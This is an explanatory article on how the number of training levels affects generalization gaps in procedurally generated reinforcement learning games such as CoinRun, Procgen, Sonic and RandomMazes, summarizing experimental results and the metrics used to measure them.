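# How the Number of Training Levels Affects Generalization in Procedurally Generated Games

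## Levels, seeds and how the gap is defined

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers often use games to test these programs, and for years they trained and tested them on the same levels. A high score could therefore mean that the program had learned the game, or only that it had learned to get through those particular levels. Procedural generation, in which an algorithm builds levels on demand, lets researchers distinguish the two by training a program on a fixed number of levels and testing it on new ones. Scores on the new levels are usually lower, and the size of the drop depends heavily on the number of training levels. Experiments since 2018 have measured this relationship.

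Most of the measurements come from games built at OpenAI. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past saws, moving enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of sixteen games that includes a much harder version of CoinRun.

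### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that plays the game. At each timestep it receives an observation (in Procgen, a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels) and takes one of 15 actions. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into a probability for each action. An episode is one run of play, normally one attempt at one level, and it ends when the agent finishes, dies or runs out of time (after 1,000 timesteps in CoinRun). The return is the total reward from one episode. Procgen's CoinRun gives 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so a mean return of 8 means the agent reached the coin in 80% of its episodes. Other games give rewards at several points in an episode. In BigFish, the agent gets a small reward for each smaller fish it eats and a large one for outgrowing every other fish.

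In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes the policy, and training consists of adjusting the network's weights. Two networks recur throughout the experiments. Nature-CNN is a small network with three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues used it for Atari games in 2015. IMPALA-CNN, which Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues introduced in *IMPALA* (2018), is a deeper network with 15 convolutional layers and residual connections, which add the input of a group of layers to its output. (IMPALA proper is a system for training on many machines at once; the experiments on level counts borrowed only its network.)

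The usual training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each round of training, the current policy plays many copies of the game in parallel. With Procgen's standard settings for hard mode, the more difficult of its two modes, 256 copies run for 256 timesteps each, so one round collects 65,536 timesteps of play and a full run of 200 million (200M) timesteps takes about 3,050 rounds. The algorithm then estimates an advantage for each action taken, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than the network had predicted. It makes several passes over the batch, three in Procgen, raising the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowering the probability of the rest. The updated policy then plays the next batch.

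Repeated passes over one batch carry a danger, which Schulman and colleagues describe as destructively large changes to the policy. PPO limits them by clipping. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A its advantage. For each timestep the algorithm maximizes

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip holds r between the two bounds and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose an action had probability 0.20 and worked out well. Raising its probability to 0.24 improves the objective, and raising it further adds nothing until the next round. All of this pushes up the return on the levels in the training set. No term in the objective refers to any other level, so whatever skill carries over is a by-product.

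### From seed to level

A level is one playable instance of a game, with its own layout, objects and appearance. The generator builds it from a number called a seed, which starts a stream of pseudorandom numbers that determine each choice the generator makes. The original CoinRun generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. Procgen's Maze picks a size between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 and carves out corridors with a standard maze algorithm. The generators also choose backgrounds and artwork.

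The same seed always gives the same level. In Procgen, playing the level adds no further randomness. Even the enemies in Chaser, which appear to wander at random, make choices determined by the seed. An agent could therefore get through a familiar level by repeating a sequence of moves that worked before, without understanding the game.

Seeds are plentiful. CoinRun has 2³² of them, about 4.3 billion. Researchers take some number N for training and test on others, and since one generator builds both groups, easy and hard levels turn up with the same chances in each. The test levels are new without being harder on average. That matters for interpretation, because a drop in score then reflects what the agent learned and not a change in the task. Luck still plays a part when N is small, since a particular hundred levels may happen to be easier than most. Cobbe and colleagues dealt with this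 in the CoinRun study by repeating the whole experiment five times and generating new training sets each time. (Papers in this field often call such repeated runs "seeds" too, which has nothing to do with the seeds of levels.)

In Procgen, the first seed and the number of levels define the split between training and test levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the common pattern of training on the 200 levels that start at seed 0 and testing on an unlimited stream that starts at seed 200. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) used 200 levels for training, 100 for testing and another 50 for choosing between versions of an agent, so that the choice used no information from the test levels. The Procgen paper recommends testing on the full distribution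 of levels. A training level could reappear there, but with 500 training levels and a supply as large as CoinRun's, the chance is about 1 in 8.6 million for any one test episode.

With unlimited levels, nearly every training episode uses a newly generated level, so the agent never becomes familiar with any of them.

These experiments test agents zero-shot, meaning that the agent plays the new levels with its weights frozen. The earlier Sonic benchmark instead let agents train on each test level first, so its scores measure how fast an agent adapts as well as what it learned beforehand.

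### The contextual Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning's standard mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. This model describes a single level well enough, but it does not represent a collection of levels, some of which the agent has seen.

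*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a contextual Markov decision process as a Markov decision process with a set of contexts and a probability distribution over them. The environment draws a context at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. In Procgen the context is the seed, which determines the starting state and the transition function (Mediratta and colleagues). The scoring rules are the same across all levels of a game. With one context fixed, the contextual process becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, which corresponds to a single level. Training and testing differ only in the distribution over contexts, which is uniform over N seeds in training and uniform over all seeds in testing.

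The context is hidden from the agent, which sees the screen but not the seed. In CoinRun, the view follows the character and shows only part of the level, so two levels can look alike at first and differ further on. A network can learn to act on details that matter for play, such as a saw two steps ahead, or on details that merely happen to identify a training level, such as a certain background together with a certain arrangement of crates.

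The definition does not guarantee that knowledge of some contexts helps with others, and Kirk and colleagues point out that one could easily design collections in which it does not. In a game where the seed decides which of 15 buttons wins, each level could have a recognizable background that gives no clue to the right button. An agent could master a thousand of these levels and still do no better than guessing on a new one. Transfer is possible in CoinRun because the levels share physics, obstacles and a goal, all supplied by the generator. How many levels an agent needs to learn this shared structure has to be found by experiment.

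### The generalization gap

Write J_train(N) for an agent's mean return on the N levels it trained on, and J_test(N) for the same agent's mean return on unseen levels from the same generator. The generalization gap is

G(N) = J_train(N) − J_test(N)

A plot of the two mean scores against N is a generalization curve, and the gap is the vertical distance between its two lines. Researchers estimate both means from a finite number of episodes (10,000 for each point in the CoinRun study), so the measured gap can be slightly negative even when the true gap is zero.

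The gap is easy to misread, as three invented agents show. They play a game with scores from 0 to 10.

| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.2 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.1 |

Agent B has the smallest gap but is the worst player. It has learned almost nothing, so its score can barely drop on unseen levels. Agent A has nearly the same gap because it has learned skills that carry over to unseen levels. Agent C has overfitted badly, meaning that much of its skill holds only on the training levels, but it still beats B on unseen levels by more than five points.

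Real agents produce the same pattern. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 levels in Procgen's easy mode for 8M timesteps, a short budget. In the shooting game StarPilot, they averaged 18.12 on training levels and 18.35 on unseen ones, while random play scored below 2. These agents were far from the best possible score, but what they had learned carried over fully to unseen levels. In CoinRun, the averages were 5.74 and 5.72, a gap of 0.02. Random play scores about 3 there, and an agent that cannot see the screen can learn to score 5, so a small gap between two scores that low is poor evidence of transfer. Cobbe and colleagues had also noticed that some games in the original Procgen results showed small gaps only because both scores were poor.

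Kirk and colleagues conclude that the gap should accompany the test score and never replace it. They add that a method can shrink the gap merely by lowering the training score, which is not an improvement in itself. However, they note that someone deploying an agent in a new setting may prefer a smaller gap to a somewhat higher test score, because training performance is then a better guide to performance in that setting.

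### Putting games on one scale

A return of 8 is good in CoinRun and poor in StarPilot, so averages across games need a common scale. Cobbe and colleagues, in the Procgen paper, use the normalized return

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R is the mean return and the two constants depend on the game and the difficulty mode. For CoinRun in hard mode R_min is 5 and R_max is 10, so a return of 8 gives (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6. An agent that gets the coin in 80% of episodes thus scores 0.6 and not 0.8. The reason lies in R_min, which is the score of a policy trained with its observations blanked out. In CoinRun such a policy reaches the coin half the time, and the scale gives no credit for that.

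Scores can fall below R_min and, in some games, above R_max. Keshari's random player in CoinRun had a return of 3.28 on unseen levels, which normalizes to −0.34. R_max is the greatest possible score in most games, but for StarPilot and FruitBot it is the score that PPO reached after 8 billion timesteps of training with larger batches.

The constants also change how large a gap looks. Subtracting one normalized return from another cancels R_min and leaves the raw gap divided by R_max − R_min. A raw gap of 2 points is therefore 0.4 in CoinRun but 0.06 in hard-mode StarPilot, where R_min is 1.5 and R_max is 35. The constants also depend on the mode, so a StarPilot return of 30 normalizes to 0.85 in hard mode and 0.45 in easy mode.

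### Levels, timesteps and visits

"More training data" can mean three different things in these experiments. One is the number of distinct levels, N. Another is the number of timesteps of play, T. The third is the number of visits per level, that is, how many episodes the agent spends on each one. If an average episode lasts L timesteps, then

visits per level ≈ T / (N × L)

In the CoinRun study, agents trained for 256M timesteps regardless of the number of levels. The agent with unlimited levels saw about 2 million of them, which implies roughly 128 timesteps per episode. At that episode length, an agent plays each level about 20,000 times with 100 training levels, about 125 times with 16,000, and about once with unlimited levels. These figures are rough because episode length changes as the agent improves. They exclude PPO's repeated passes over a batch, which reuse recorded play.

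A long training run on few levels produces a lot of data about a small part of the game. Procgen's recommended easy-mode run trains for 25M timesteps on 200 levels, an average of 125,000 per level. The hard-mode run trains for 200M timesteps on 500 levels, or 400,000 per level.

The formula also means that, for a given episode length, no generalization curve can vary N alone. If the experimenter holds T fixed, as in the CoinRun study, adding levels gives the agent more variety but less practice on each level, and any change in the scores reflects both. Holding visits per level fixed instead would mean increasing T along with N, so the agent with more levels would also get more training.

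## Sonic and other early tests with few levels

Before CoinRun, researchers at OpenAI tried to measure generalization with hand-designed levels. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) took 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games, used 47 for training and held out 11 for testing. In these games, the player runs and jumps through side-scrolling levels towards a goal, usually to the right.

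### The Sonic benchmark

The Sonic games consist of zones, most of which contain two or three acts, and each act counts as one level. Acts in the same zone tend to share textures and objects but have different layouts. To pick the test levels, Nichol and colleagues chose zones at random from those with more than one act, then took a random act from each. Every test level therefore had at least one other act from its zone in the training set. For example, Green Hill Zone Act 2 was a test level, while Acts 1 and 3 were training levels. The split mostly tests whether an agent can handle new layouts rather than new scenery.

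An agent earns up to 9,000 points for covering the horizontal distance to the end of a level, whatever the level's length, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for speed. It loses points for moving left, even though some levels require it. In one stretch of Labyrinth Zone, an average player spends 20 to 30 seconds moving left and then regaining the lost distance.

At test time, the agent plays each of the 11 levels for 1M timesteps, about 18 hours of game time, and can keep learning throughout, so the main score is not zero-shot. This score is the mean return over all episodes in that period, including early failures, averaged over the levels.

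Nichol and colleagues tested PPO and Rainbow, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and learns from stored past play. They ran each algorithm from scratch on the test levels, then again after pretraining it on the 47 training levels. They also wrote a simple script, JERK, which ignores the screen and repeats the move sequences that have scored best more and more often. For the human scores, four people practiced on the training levels for two hours, then played each test level for one hour.

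| Player | Experience before the test levels | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 1488.8 |
| PPO | Pretrained on 47 levels | 3127.9 |
| Rainbow | None | 2748.6 |
| Rainbow | Pretrained on 47 levels | 2969.2 |
| JERK | None | 1904.0 |
| Humans | Two hours of practice | 7438.2 |

Pretraining more than doubled PPO's score, so some of what the agent learned on the training levels transferred. The gain was uneven, and Green Hill alone accounts for about a third of it. In Star Light Zone Act 3, the pretrained agent scored lower than the agent trained from scratch (1445.3 against 2134.4), even though the pretraining had included the zone's other two acts and the agent scored over 6,000 on both.

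Rainbow's 221-point gain from pretraining is too close to the margins of error (102 and 170 points) to mean much. The best pretrained agent beat Rainbow trained from scratch by only 14%. JERK's result also raises doubts about the benchmark, because a script that takes no input from the screen outscored PPO trained from scratch. Agents evidently earned much of their score by learning a single level during the test period, and Nichol and colleagues acknowledge that mastering a Sonic level involves some memorization.

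The gap between the agents' scores and the human score was measured in 2018. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent that was trained on over 10,000 hours of play from 134 games and completed the main story of a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion absent from its training data.

### The joint-training curve

Nichol and colleagues pretrained PPO by joint training, in which one network learns all the training levels at once. They ran 188 copies of the game, four for each level, and averaged the updates so that every level had equal weight. They periodically tested the network both zero-shot and after the usual 1M timesteps on each test level.

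Zero-shot scores on the 11 test levels barely rose after the first few million timesteps of joint training on the 47 training levels. When the agent was then trained further on the test levels, longer joint training improved its scores there, up to roughly 50M timesteps, or about a million per training level. Beyond that point, more joint training raised scores only on the training levels.

flyyufelix (2018), who reached fifth place on the leaderboard of a contest OpenAI held on the benchmark, found the same pattern with the same split. He saved copies of a jointly trained PPO agent at eight points between 2M and 200M timesteps and then trained each copy on the held-out levels. The benefit stopped growing after about 20M. His setup differed in several ways, including much smaller batches, so the two experiments agree on the shape of the curve better than on where it flattens.

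At the end of joint training, Nichol and colleagues' agent averaged 5083.6 on the training levels. It reached 3926.3 on the test levels after training there for a million timesteps. Because of that extra training, the difference between the two scores understates the generalization gap. The agent had not mastered the training levels either. It scored above 9,000 on nine of the 47 levels and below 2,000 on nine others.

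This curve plots scores against training time with the number of training levels fixed at 47, so it cannot show whether training on 500 levels would have delayed the plateau or raised it. The Sonic games do not contain 500 levels.

### The limits of a fixed stock of levels

The Sonic benchmark has 58 levels, so an experimenter can compare training on 10 with training on 40, but every level added to the training set leaves one fewer for testing. The benchmark also has too few levels to cover most of the range tested in later maze experiments. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 simple generated mazes. The best agents reached the optimal score on their training mazes at every training set size. On new mazes, agents trained on 10 did badly, and scores rose with the number of training mazes.

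Zhang and colleagues also tested how much an agent can memorize by randomly flipping the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes, so an object that was good in one maze might be bad in the next. Even when good and bad were equally likely, which made good play on new mazes impossible by design, agents with small training sets came close to the best possible training score.

Hand-made test sets also become less useful once people can tune agents to them. In OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), 229 teams submitted Sonic agents to a public leaderboard, which used five test levels that OpenAI had made in a level editor. Teams could see their scores and watch videos of their agents, so they could tune the agents to those five levels. OpenAI needed a new test set for the final ranking, and skilled designers had to build 11 more levels. With a level generator, a new test set requires only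 new seeds.

The contest results were also hard to interpret. The winner scored 4,692, a version of Rainbow with no pretraining came second with 4,446, and OpenAI's own pretrained PPO scored 4,070. The third-placed entrant added training levels from Sonic games for other consoles, which comes closest to a test of a larger N, but he also changed the network and the training settings, so nobody can tell how much the extra levels contributed. On the leaderboard, flyyufelix saw a single algorithm's score vary by as much as 1,000 points in either direction between submissions. After the contest, he learned that Rainbow could reach 6,000 there without pretraining if just two settings were tuned, which was higher than his own pretrained agent's score.

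Cobbe and colleagues concluded in the Procgen paper that agents struggled to generalize from the Sonic benchmark's few training levels and that progress on the benchmark was hard to measure.

### Two training levels per game

The General Video Game AI framework (GVGAI) offers well over a hundred small arcade games whose levels are grids of text characters. Most of the games come with only five levels. From 2017, its learning competition gave entrants two levels of each of three games and tested their agents on three hidden levels of each. *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that four of the five entries in 2020 ranked below an agent that pressed buttons at random. The organizers had made that year's hidden levels by editing or combining the training levels, so the two sets were not very different. However, some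 entrants trained on a single level or had their agents play randomly in some of the games, so the ranking is weak evidence about the value of a second level.

A more careful experiment came from Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*. They trained agents on one or two of a game's five levels and tested them zero-shot on all five. Their algorithm was advantage actor-critic (A2C), which uses advantages as PPO does but has no clipping. In Missile Command, a game without randomness, agents trained on the first two levels won nearly every time on those two. They won 0% to 2% of the time on the next two. (The fifth level is impossible to lose.)

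In Seaquest, where the player uses a submarine to rescue divers, standard A2C agents trained on the first two levels won 53% of their games across all five levels. Replacing the second level with the fourth, where divers appear five times as often, raised that to 100%, though Balla and colleagues left out one of the three training runs because it had failed to learn. When N is as small as 2, a score depends heavily on which levels are in the training set, so a curve plotted from a single training set at each N would be mostly noise.

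### Generated levels for four games

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, kept the GVGAI games but replaced the fixed levels with generators for Zelda, Solarfox, Frogs and Boulderdash. The Zelda generator builds a maze, removes some of the walls, puts the player on an empty tile, and then places a key, a door and enemies far from the player. A difficulty setting from 0 to 1 controls features such as the number of enemies and the complexity of the layout. The researchers estimate that each generator can produce around 10⁸ different levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty.

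Justesen and colleagues trained A2C agents on a new level in every episode, so the number of training levels was effectively unlimited. One group trained at a fixed difficulty. The other trained with a method they call Progressive PCG (procedural content generation), in which difficulty started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. The researchers then tested the agents on 30 generated levels at each of two difficulties, and on the five hand-made levels that come with each game.

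The table gives mean scores for agents trained at fixed difficulty 1 and for progressive agents. The generated test levels are at difficulty 1, and the hand-made columns average scores over the five hand-made levels.

| Game (training timesteps) | Generated: fixed | Generated: progressive | Generated: maximum | Hand-made: fixed | Hand-made: progressive | Hand-made: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
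| Zelda (100M) | 4.38 | 4.51 | 6.87 | 1.39 | 2.41 | 8.40 |
| Solarfox (40M) | 32.43 | 21.40 | 51.83 | 28.39 | 17.30 | 46.00 |
| Frogs (40M) | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Boulderdash (60M) | 8.32 | 4.86 | 29.80 | 6.97 | 1.77 | 50.00 |

Progressive difficulty made the biggest difference in Frogs, a version of Frogger in which the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal. Agents that started on the hardest levels never learned to win, while those that started on small, easy levels reached full difficulty and won 57% of the hardest generated levels. The method backfired in Boulderdash, where agents kept dying once enemies and boulders appeared, so difficulty never rose above about 0.2 and they got no practice on harder levels. The Solarfox results are less reliable than the others because they come from one training run at fixed difficulty and three with progressive difficulty,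 while the other games had at least four of each.

Transfer to hand-made levels varied just as much. In Solarfox, the fixed-difficulty agent earned about 62% of the maximum on both generated and hand-made levels. In Frogs, the agents that won most of the generated levels won none of the hand-made ones. To look for an explanation, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels of each game and mapped them alongside the hand-made ones. All the hand-made Boulderdash levels lay far from the generated ones, which were more varied and cave-like. One hand-made Frogs level has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four were near a small cluster of generated levels, and the researchers could not fully explain why the agents failed on those too.

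Zelda was the only game in which agents were also trained on hand-made levels, which allows a rough comparison of different numbers of training levels after 60M timesteps. An agent trained on one hand-made level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level and 0.51 on the hardest generated levels, where random play scores 0.22. Training on four hand-made levels raised the score on these generated levels to 2.37, and training on unlimited generated levels raised it to 3.56 at fixed difficulty and 4.28 with the progressive method. The order changed on the one hand-made level that none of these last three agents had seen, where the agent trained on four hand-made levels scored 1.91, the progressive agent 0.96 and the fixed-difficulty agent −0.62. A single test level is weak evidence, but together with the results from Frogs and Boulderdash it suggests that a huge number of training levels helps mainly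 on levels that resemble them.

These experiments jump from four levels to an unlimited supply and change the source of the levels at the same time. To measure generalization between those extremes, researchers needed to test many values of N, using a single generator for both training and test levels. Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun for this purpose.

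## CoinRun: test success from 100 levels to an unlimited supply

CoinRun is simpler than Sonic. Touching a saw or an enemy, or falling into a chasm, ends the episode, and the only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin. Cobbe and colleagues could therefore report every score as the percentage of levels an agent completed, without normalizing.

The generator picks difficulty 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so about a third of the levels in any large training set are hard. The researchers found that this mixture works as a curriculum. An agent that cannot yet finish a hard level can still learn to jump over a saw in an easy one.

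The right moment to jump depends on the character's speed, which a single image does not show. The researchers therefore painted two small squares in the top left corner of each image, one for horizontal speed and one for vertical. This let the agents play from single images, and neither network in the main experiment had any memory of earlier ones.

### Levels as a unit of training data

Each CoinRun seed produces one complete level, so an experimenter can choose exactly how many levels to use. In the code that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues released, one option sets the number of levels, N, and another selects a different set of the same size. With N set to 500 and the second option left at its default, the code produces the same 500 levels that the study used.

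The fixed training sets contained 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 levels, and a ninth group of agents had an unlimited supply. Two networks were each trained five times in all nine conditions, for a total of 90 runs of 256M timesteps each. Even the agents with 16,000 levels attempted each level more than a hundred times, which gave them ample opportunity to memorize it.

Each score is zero-shot and comes from 10,000 episodes, so its standard error is at most half a point. The spread across repeated runs was wider, up to about 3 points, but most score differences between training set sizes are much larger.

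### Success on training levels and new levels

The table shows the percentage of levels completed at three of the training set sizes. Both the training levels and the new levels cover all three difficulties.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN: training | Nature-CNN: new | Gap | IMPALA-CNN: training | IMPALA-CNN: new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
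| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 0.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks played those levels almost perfectly but failed a third of new ones. With 16,000, both did nearly as well on new levels as on the training levels.

Nature-CNN's gap shrank by 31 points between 100 and 16,000 training levels, but about 10 of those points came from worse play on the training levels. The small network could nearly memorize 100 levels but not 16,000. IMPALA-CNN's success on its training levels barely changed, so almost all of the reduction in its gap came from better play on new levels.

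Almost every level is new to an agent training on an unlimited supply, so its training success (90.9% for Nature-CNN and 98.1% for IMPALA-CNN) is also a fair estimate of its success on unseen levels. Nature-CNN trained on 16,000 levels scored more than 3 points below this estimate on unseen levels, about twice its generalization gap. The gap is smaller because the 16,000-level agent also did slightly worse on its own training levels than the unlimited agent did. IMPALA-CNN trained on 16,000 levels was only about 0.4 points short.

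Cobbe and colleagues also tested the agents using only new, high-difficulty levels, to separate good agents more clearly. These are the results for all nine training sets, in percentages.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN: training | Nature-CNN: new hard levels | IMPALA-CNN: training | IMPALA-CNN: new hard levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 30.5 | 99.4 | 30.4 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 36.6 | 99.2 | 54.8 |
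| 1,000 | 95.7 | 39.4 | 97.7 | 66.4 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 43.3 | 97.8 | 78.7 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 50.6 | 97.7 | 87.2 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 61.2 | 98.1 | 93.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 70.3 | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 95.5 |

The difference between the two columns is not the generalization gap, because the training levels include easy ones. In the bottom row, Nature-CNN trained on unlimited levels and had no fixed set to memorize, yet its two scores differ by nearly 14 points, only because the test levels are harder.

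The hard-level scores are more useful for comparing agents, and they show that agents needed the most training data to do well on hard levels. An agent trained on 100 levels completed about 30% of new hard levels but 67% of new levels overall. Since each difficulty is equally common, it must have completed roughly 85% of the easier ones. Nature-CNN trained on 16,000 levels had an overall gap of 1.7 points, but on hard levels it was still 7 points behind the same network trained on unlimited levels. Its score was still rising between 12,000 and 16,000 levels. IMPALA-CNN did better at every size from 500 levels up, and its score had almost levelled off by 8,000.

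### What "thousands of levels" means

Cobbe and colleagues summed up the Nature-CNN results by saying that agents overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels and still overfit somewhat with 16,000. It is tempting to shorten this to "CoinRun takes thousands of levels", but that statement is incomplete without a network, a training budget and a tolerated gap. Call the tolerated gap δ. The number of levels needed is then the smallest N for which

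G(N) ≤ δ

If δ is 12 points, 4,000 levels are enough for Nature-CNN. If δ is 2 points, Nature-CNN needs between 4,000 and 16,000 levels, while IMPALA-CNN needs at most 4,000. If δ is 1 point, even 16,000 levels are too few for Nature-CNN. Agents trained on 100 levels could already complete two thirds of new ones, so none of these thresholds marks where transfer begins.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) later measured more of the curve in *Understanding RL Vision*, training agents on the original CoinRun with seven training set sizes from 100 to 100,000 levels. They wanted to know whether a network's internal features become easier to interpret as training levels become more varied, and they also measured success on training and new levels. Their network had five convolutional layers and no residual connections. They trained two agents at each size and tested each on 10,000 training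 levels and 10,000 new ones, drawn with replacement. The table shows the average of the two agents.

| Training levels | Training success (%) | Success on new levels (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97 | 62.97 | 37.0 |
| 300 | 99.84 | 67.30 | 32.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.69 | 74.20 | 25.5 |
| 3,000 | 99.56 | 90.12 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 99.43 | 97.49 | 1.9 |
| 30,000 | 99.53 | 98.78 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 99.47 | 99.30 | 0.2 |

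For this network, keeping the gap within 10 points requires 3,000 levels, within 2 points 10,000, within 1 point 30,000, and within half a point 100,000. These are the smallest sizes tested that meet each tolerance, so the true thresholds may be somewhat lower. The number of levels needed thus varies by a factor of more than 30 within one game and one network, depending only on how small a gap the experimenter wants.

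Success on new levels rose most steeply between 1,000 and 3,000 training levels, by 16 points. Training success stayed above 99% throughout, so the gap shrank almost entirely because the agents played better on new levels. Hilton and colleagues' network needed more levels than IMPALA-CNN to get its gap below 2 points. The network may not be the only reason, because they also used larger batches and trained their main agent for about 2 billion timesteps, roughly eight times as long as Cobbe and colleagues did.

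Hilton and colleagues also examined an agent trained on 100 levels. Its estimate of its chances of success rose smoothly as it moved through a level, which suggests that it had memorized how many timesteps remained. The features behind this estimate responded to irrelevant background objects. Such an agent can do very well on a level it knows but gets the wrong cues from a new one.

### The same question in Super Mario

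In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) found that the number of levels needed also depends on what the agent is rewarded for. They trained PPO agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 generated Super Mario levels. All the agents earned rewards for progress and for winning. "Runners" got nothing else, "killers" got a bonus for defeating enemies, and "collectors" got one for coins and power-ups. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 held-out levels that each type of agent won.

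| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

Going from 10,000 to 50,000 levels helped collectors a lot, barely helped runners, and made killers worse. Arimura and colleagues suggest that killers got too little practice. All the agents trained for the same number of timesteps, so those with 50,000 levels had a fifth as many timesteps per level as those with 10,000, and fighting enemies may take more practice than running past them.

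These percentages are not comparable with CoinRun's. Each agent had ten attempts at a level and needed to succeed only once, so 64.8% overstates how often an agent would succeed on a single attempt. The researchers also kept only test levels with more than 10 coins and more than 10 enemies, which makes the test set different from the training set. They report no success rates on the training levels, so we can't calculate a generalization gap. The results do show that thousands of levels can matter in another platform game, and that adding levels can eventually hurt performance when the training budget is fixed.

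Arimura and colleagues note that they varied the number of levels without measuring how different the levels were, another limitation that also applies to the CoinRun sweeps. Two seeds can produce nearly identical short levels that still count as two.

### RandomMazes

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the number of training levels in a second game, RandomMazes, and found that agents needed many more levels to generalize than in CoinRun. Each level is a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide. The agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch of cells around it and moves one cell at a time. It gets a fixed reward for reaching the goal, and each episode lasts at most 500 timesteps.

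In a maze 25 cells wide, the patch covers at most 81 of 625 cells, or 13%. An agent without memory could not tell whether it had already tried a corridor. The researchers therefore added a long short-term memory (LSTM) to IMPALA-CNN. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries information from one timestep to the next, so it can in principle track where the agent has been.

The agents trained for 256M timesteps, as in CoinRun, with three runs at each training set size. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved.

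| Training mazes | Training | New mazes, all sizes | Gap | New mazes over 20 cells wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 24.0 | 37.0 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.9 | 92.3 |

With 16,000 training levels, IMPALA-CNN had a gap of 0.3 points in CoinRun, while IMPALA-CNN with an added LSTM had a gap of nearly 12 points in RandomMazes. Getting the gap below 2 points took 64,000 levels in RandomMazes, whereas 4,000 were enough in CoinRun. Large mazes required even more training levels. Agents trained on 128,000 mazes solved 96.4% of new mazes over 20 cells wide, and agents trained on 256,000 solved 97.3%, close to the 97.8% for agents trained on unlimited mazes.

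The network could learn to solve large unseen mazes in the same number of timesteps, provided the mazes kept changing. So the failures with 1,000 or 16,000 mazes were not caused by a network incapable of the task or too short a training run.

### Why mazes need more levels

Part of the explanation is that a good route through one maze is useless in another. In CoinRun, "go right and jump over the saw" works almost everywhere, so learning it on one level helps on others. Mazes share only the rules and general search methods, such as following the right-hand wall. The number of possible mazes also grows quickly with size. A grid of 3 by 3 rooms has 192 layouts in which exactly one route connects any two rooms, but a grid of 5 by 5 rooms has more than 557 million, so agents can hardly cover the larger sizes by remembering examples.

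The reward also favours a remembered route over a general search because PPO discounts later rewards, by a factor of 0.999 per timestep in these experiments. A reward of 1 is worth 0.96 at the start of the episode if the agent reaches the goal in 40 timesteps, but only 0.74 if it takes 300. If the agent can recognize a training maze, it gets a higher discounted reward by going straight to the goal than by following the wall, and the training objective doesn't measure whether the method would work in other mazes.

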